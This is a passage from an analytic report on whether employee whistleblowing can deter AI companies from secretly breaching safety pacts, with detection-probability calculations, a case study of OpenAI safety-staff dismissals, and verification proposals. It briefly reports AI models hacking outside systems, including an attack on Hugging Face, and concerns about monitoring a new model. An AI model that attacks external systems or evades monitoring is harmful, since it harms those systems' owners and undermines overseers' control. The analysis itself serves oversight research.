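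Some people who give general warnings may know of specific breaches that they can't describe without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised Kokotajlo's group without charge, pointed out that whistleblower protection typically covers reports of illegal activity, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. Other people who give general warnings may have nothing specific to reveal, and outsiders can't easily tell which people know of breaches.

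It can be hard to prove that rushed safety work breaks a promise. In 2024 some OpenAI employees complained that the company had hurried the safety tests of its model GPT-4o. The Sun Journal reported that a company representative agreed time had been tight but said the team had rehearsed the tests for weeks. Executives had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. Both accounts could be true. A hurried evaluation is disappointing, but it is a provable breach only if the company has promised a minimum length or a fixed list of tests.

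OpenAI had an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns in 2024. But several current employees endorsed the open letter only anonymously, because according to Kokotajlo they feared retaliation, and Kahn's sources took their complaint to a reporter. At least some staff evidently didn't trust the internal channels to protect them or to get results. These cases don't show how common that distrust was, since employees who were satisfied with the hotline had no reason to call the press.

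### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff: program manager Jasmine Wang and researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

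OpenAI said that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) connected this with work involving an outside evaluation organisation. OpenAI later told Forlini only that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published details of any violation.

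The three deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to Koch, she said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.
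- Balesni, who had worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He and his co-authors wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In a joint letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they warned that such abrupt dismissals were making the remaining staff afraid to speak. They also denied leaking the concerns, reported by the news site The Information on 1 September, about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model.

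Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish what it found in their messages. But an employer that wanted to punish staff for being too open with evaluators could give the same explanation. This is also not a clear case of retaliation against a whistleblower, because none of the three had publicly exposed a specific secret breach.

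For deterrence, the real reason the three lost their jobs may matter less than what their colleagues believe. An OpenAI engineer thinking of telling METR about a skipped test now knows that METR's main technical contact lost his job, and that he says it was for talking to METR. OpenAI could reduce the fear of being fired for this by publishing clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators, even if it never reveals what the three did.

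They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so yet, since METR is one of the four organisations it signed agreements with in November. But evaluators need employees to tell them which records to ask for. If staff answer only the questions they are asked, and copy in a lawyer each time, even an evaluator working in the company's offices may miss a breach that half a dozen employees know about.

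## Applying the figures to an AI safety pact

Suppose that several AI companies agree to limit the computing power used in any single training run, and one of them secretly exceeds the limit. It needs to hide the breach for three months, because by then the new model will have given it a lead that the others can't take away, and later exposure would not harm it. How large does the sanction have to be to make the breach unprofitable?

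The illustration below uses figures from different kinds of fraud, so it is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting what a real company would do.

### Three months of secrecy

The calculation assumes a detection probability of 33%, the best estimate for misconduct at large American companies. For the detection lag it uses two medians from examiners' files: 12 months, which is typical of all their cases, and 24 months, which is typical of false accounts and fraud by executives. It also assumes a constant hazard rate among the breaches that eventually come to light. If the median lag is m months, the chance of exposure within t months is then

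p = 0.33 × (1 − 2^(−t/m))

For three months and a 12-month median, the bracket is 0.159 and p is 5.3%. For a 24-month median, p is 2.7%.

If the company keeps its gain even when caught, the sanction has to exceed 1/p times the gain, which is 19 times with the shorter lag and 37 times with the longer one. Employees account for about 12% of exposures, so the chance that one of them exposes the breach in time is 0.6% with the shorter lag and 0.3% with the longer one. If only employees could expose the breach, the sanction would have to be about 160 or 300 times the gain.

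Sanctions of that size are hard to imagine for the largest AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. If exposure cost such a company a fifth of its value, about the average fall in share prices when frauds at large American companies came out, it would lose $280 billion. But a 5.3% chance of that loss is an expected loss of only about $15 billion, so any breach worth more than about 1% of the company's value would still be profitable. A three-month lead in AI could easily be worth more than that.

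The assumption of a constant hazard rate probably slightly overstates the chance that employees will expose a breach early. When a company has ordered the breach, somebody has to notice it, decide that it matters and find an outsider to tell, so exposure in the first few weeks is unlikely. The frauds in the examiners' files came out slightly faster at first than a constant rate implies, and a similar correction would raise the 5.3% to about 6%, but most of them were frauds against the firm.

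### Changing the inputs

The table starts from the 12-month median and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | Chance of exposure in time | Sanction needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.3% | 19 |
| 15% of breaches ever come to light | 2.4% | 42 |
| 50% ever come to light | 8.0% | 13 |
| All eventually come to light | 16% | 6 |
| Median lag of 36 months | 1.9% | 54 |
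| Median lag of 3 months | 17% | 6 |
| Lead pays off after 1 month | 1.9% | 54 |
| Lead pays off after 6 months | 9.7% | 10 |
| Lead pays off after 12 months | 17% | 6 |
| Employees ten times as likely to expose it | 11% | 9 |
| 80% come to light, 3-month median lag, lead pays off after 6 months | 60% | 1.7 |

Even if every breach came to light eventually, the sanction would have to be six times the gain, because most of the exposures would come too late. Making employees ten times as likely to speak only halves the required sanction, because they start from such a low rate. The last row shows that several improvements together can reverse the result by lowering the required sanction to 1.7 times the gain, which a court or a group of angry customers might plausibly impose.

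If exposure has to come within the three months, taking away the gain lowers the required sanction only from 19 to 18 times the gain. Being able to punish the company later matters much more, because the relevant chance of exposure is then the full 33%, and the sanction only has to be three times the gain, or twice if exposure also takes away the gain. (For a company that discounts the future by 1% a month, three times becomes about 3.6.) So the need for an enormous sanction comes mostly from the assumption that nobody can punish the company once it has gained from its lead. That might be true of a company that is about to build AI far ahead of everyone else's, but it seems much less likely for one that has merely released a better model a few months early.

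More witnesses also raise the chance of exposure, if they understand what they are seeing. Suppose that the 0.6% comes from fourteen witnesses who act independently. Each then has about a 0.045% chance of exposing the breach within three months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 people publicly listed as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people knew about the breach and each had the same 0.045% chance, the chance of exposure would be 12%. With 1,254 people, it would be 43%. But if the company has split up the run so that only three people see its full size, the chance is about 0.1%.

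Raising each person's willingness to speak could do more. With fourteen witnesses, a 5% chance that each speaks gives about an even chance of exposure. That is more than a hundred times the borrowed rate, but it still means that 19 out of 20 witnesses say nothing, so a pact doesn't need most employees to speak up.

### How long a lead has to stay hidden

The three months are a guess, though a recent proposal is for a similar period. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. A company that secretly skipped the pause would have to hide this for at most 60 to 90 days, because after that it could start the work openly. With a 12-month median lag, the chance of exposure in that time is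 3.6% to 5.3%. Someone might still learn from logs years later when the work began, but the next model would already exist by then.

Leads between AI developers also seem to last months rather than years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A breach that has to stay secret that long has a 9.7% chance of being exposed.

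Faster AI progress shortens the time a company needs for the same work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If work that used to take six months now takes three, the chance of exposure falls from 9.7% to 5.3%, unless employees also report twice as fast. There is little reason to think they would. AI may help a frightened engineer write a complaint, but it won't help them decide much faster whether to risk their career.

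Rivals speed up as well, which makes a short lead less valuable, although this may not hold if the lead helps the company develop AI faster. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes early signs that AI is accelerating its own development and predicts that this will increase competitive pressure. If an oversized model can do useful research, the company benefits as soon as it uses the model internally, perhaps months before a release that might make outsiders suspicious.

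A large training run also takes time, however. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of computing power as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and somebody could talk at any point in those months. Six months may therefore be more realistic than three for a very large run, while a company could benefit within weeks from skipping a pause or evaluation. All of these periods are much shorter than the two years that examiners typically found for fraud by executives.

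### How AI staff differ from other employees

The borrowed rates come mostly from people such as accountants and hospital staff. AI researchers might be much more willing to speak up, partly because many of them care about safety for its own sake. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found moral motives in at least 87% of them. Concern about harming the organisation was a deterrent for only two of the 30. But everyone in the sample spoke up, so we can't tell from it how many people with equally strong morals kept quiet.

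The sample is less encouraging about speed. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick by ordinary standards but could still be too late for a three-month breach. Half first told someone inside the organisation. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. Using that as the detection lag gives the 1.9% in the table, though wrongdoing can end before anyone exposes it or continue afterwards. Famous cases may also have lasted unusually long, which could partly explain why they became famous.

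AI staff have better job prospects than most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher with offers like that has little need to worry about money. But a rival might not hire someone who had just exposed their last employer, and Beri and Baker expect the industry's high pay and close social circles to give employees more to lose by reporting.

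AI employees have a clearer advantage in technical understanding. An engineer who sees the logs of a training run can work out how much computing power it used and which records would convince another expert. A hospital clerk who notices strange bills, by contrast, often can't tell fraud from a change in billing rules.

However, employees who own shares lose money when their company gets into trouble. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee with 0.001% of the company would hold $20 million, and a scandal that cut the share price by a fifth would cost them $4 million. This incentive to stay quiet weakens once employees can sell their shares on the stock market, so a listing might make some of them freer to talk.

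The law offers AI staff little help. Many breaches are legal, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that whistleblower protections are generally weaker in the private sector than in government. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Limiting who can see what helps protect models from spies, but it also keeps employees from finding out about a breach.

Recent experience suggests that AI staff raise concerns but the public hears of them late. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, so the warnings were probably at least four months old when the Times reported them.

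There may also be fewer human witnesses as AI agents take over research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives, data centre staff and those who oversee the agents, but automation could still leave only two or three people who understand a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest training the agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but the engineers who removed it would then know that something was wrong.

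AI staff are probably more likely to expose a breach than the employees behind the 0.6% figure, perhaps several times more likely. That would help, but as the table shows, even if they were ten times as likely to do so, the sanction needed to deter a breach would still be nine times the gain.

### Whistleblowers in proposals for verifying agreements

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually include a role for whistleblowers. Most of these proposals concern agreements between governments, where a state that breaks the agreement may be able to imprison anyone who reports the violation, so they are designed for harsher conditions than a pact between American companies would face.

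Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews likely to be effective. They rate both as highly feasible and ready in less than a year, whereas many of the technical methods they survey need years of research, but they give no detection rate. Precedents show that governments can set up such programmes. However, the fraud figures come partly from industries that already had hotlines and legal protection, and the typical fraud there still lasted a year or more.

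Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

They argue that any one of these layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but they also call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The fraud figures fit the second judgment much better, since a layer with a 0.6% or even a 10% chance of exposing a breach in time can't verify compliance on its own.

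Unlike a hotline, their programme would have all employees regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone out as an informer. There they could read what their employer had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. They would know what the company had promised and wouldn't have to take the first step, which would address two common reasons for silence. If a verifier talks to all fourteen witnesses during the three months, and each has a 5% chance of revealing the breach, the chance of exposure is 51% and the sanction only has to be about twice the gain. If the company manages to send only three of the fourteen, the chance is 14% and the sanction has to be seven times the gain. Nobody has tried such a scheme on AI companies, and the 5% is an assumption, but it is low enough to make the idea worth testing.

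Whistleblowers could also make the technical layers harder to cheat. A company that wants to fool a power sensor or tamper with a chip needs specialists, each of whom might report it. The 0.6% figure doesn't include this benefit, since it covers only people who happened to know about a fraud.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. It would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and offer them asylum. It leaves out rewards, partly because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. According to the treaty's commentary, the possibility of whistleblowing deters violations.

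This may be true of big projects, but a run that breaks the treaty's limit could be quite small. By the treaty's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 calculations. A cluster of 128 chips could therefore do it in three months, and the chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. A handful of people could run such a cluster. Scher and colleagues concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, so inspectors would need whistleblowers most for small projects, where the fewest people could report a violation. A run that only just exceeds the limit would bring a small advantage today, but a larger one as better methods got more out of the same computing power.

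Limits on research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective at detecting covert projects. Even the most effective mechanisms could still miss most covert projects. Scher also cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need computing power but no human experts. Such a project would have almost no witnesses who could report it.

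One of Scher's cheaper ideas may suit a pact between companies better than one between hostile states. Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is going on. Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary, which could pick people who know nothing. In a company, though, a research manager who has to sign has a reason to ask questions first, and one who knows about a breach must either lie in writing or refuse to sign. If false statements were a crime, as they are when American executives certify their companies' accounts, signatories would also have a motive to report breaches, which witnesses to a broken voluntary promise otherwise lack.

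### Who would impose the sanction

All of this assumes that a sanction follows exposure. The companies have at least shown some interest in restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting this into practice would be harder. The signatories of the White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and chosen January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These deadlines make a broken promise easier to prove, but they don't increase the penalty for breaking it.

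The American government could impose a heavy sanction. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. This shows that officials can take a leading model off the market without waiting for a new law, though it wasn't a punishment for breaching the accord, which didn't exist yet. Officials may be reluctant to do the same to a company whose breach has just put it ahead of China. Amodei has suggested letting the government block training runs or releases, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

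If the government could block a model months after its release, late exposure would again help deter violations, and a sanction of two or three times the gain might be enough. A credible power to do this would therefore deter violations more than a large increase in the number of whistleblowers would.

The draft treaty leaves enforcement to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could demand more monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions. But surprise inspections need the council's consensus, so while it has only those two members, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The other could then act alone on "credible evidence", with measures ranging from trade restrictions to military strikes as a last resort. Because a violation could go unpunished or lead to war, a potential whistleblower would find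 it hard to predict the effect of a report.

### Acting on an unproven accusation

A whistleblower's report usually starts an investigation, which uses up part of the three months. If the investigation takes one month, the report has to arrive within the first two. The chance of that falls from 5.3% to 3.6%, and the necessary sanction rises from 19 to 28 times the gain. To limit the delay, the draft treaty gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. But governments may hesitate to invoke this procedure. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that no country has ever done so. Governments may have quieter ways to settle their suspicions, but they evidently dislike making formal accusations.

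Rivals would also have good reason to doubt a single accusation, because true reports would be so rare that a few mistaken ones could outnumber them. Suppose that companies are in breach 10% of the time and that 10,000 companies are watched for three months each. Of the 1,000 in breach, employees would expose about 6 at the borrowed rate. If one in a thousand of the 9,000 innocent companies faced a mistaken accusation, there would be 9 false reports, and only 40% of all reports would be true.

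Punishing innocent companies also weakens the reason to comply, as Beri and Baker point out. If a company that keeps its promise still has a chance f of suffering the sanction, then keeping the promise avoids only the difference between p and f, and the sanction has to exceed

G/(p − f)

With p at 5.3%, an f of 1% raises the sanction needed for deterrence from 19 to about 24 times the gain. If f were as high as p, no sanction would deter anyone.

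So rivals probably wouldn't, and shouldn't, abandon a pact because of one employee's word. They could respond in steps. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification and investigating the activity more closely, then moving to more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, switching off some of the accused party's computers until the matter is settled. They also mention partial penalties for ambiguous evidence, which would stop a company from getting away with a series of breaches that nobody can fully prove. But if rivals imposed 40% of the penalty whenever an accusation was 40% likely to be true, the full penalty would have to be two and a half times as large to deter as well as before.

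A second piece of evidence can quickly make an accusation much more credible. Scher proposes testing models for gains in ability that the declared training can't explain. If such a gain is three times as likely at a company in breach as at an honest one, finding it raises the chance that the accusation is true from 40% to 67%. That may still be too low to justify ending the pact, but it is surely high enough for the other companies to insist that an independent evaluator see the training records that week.
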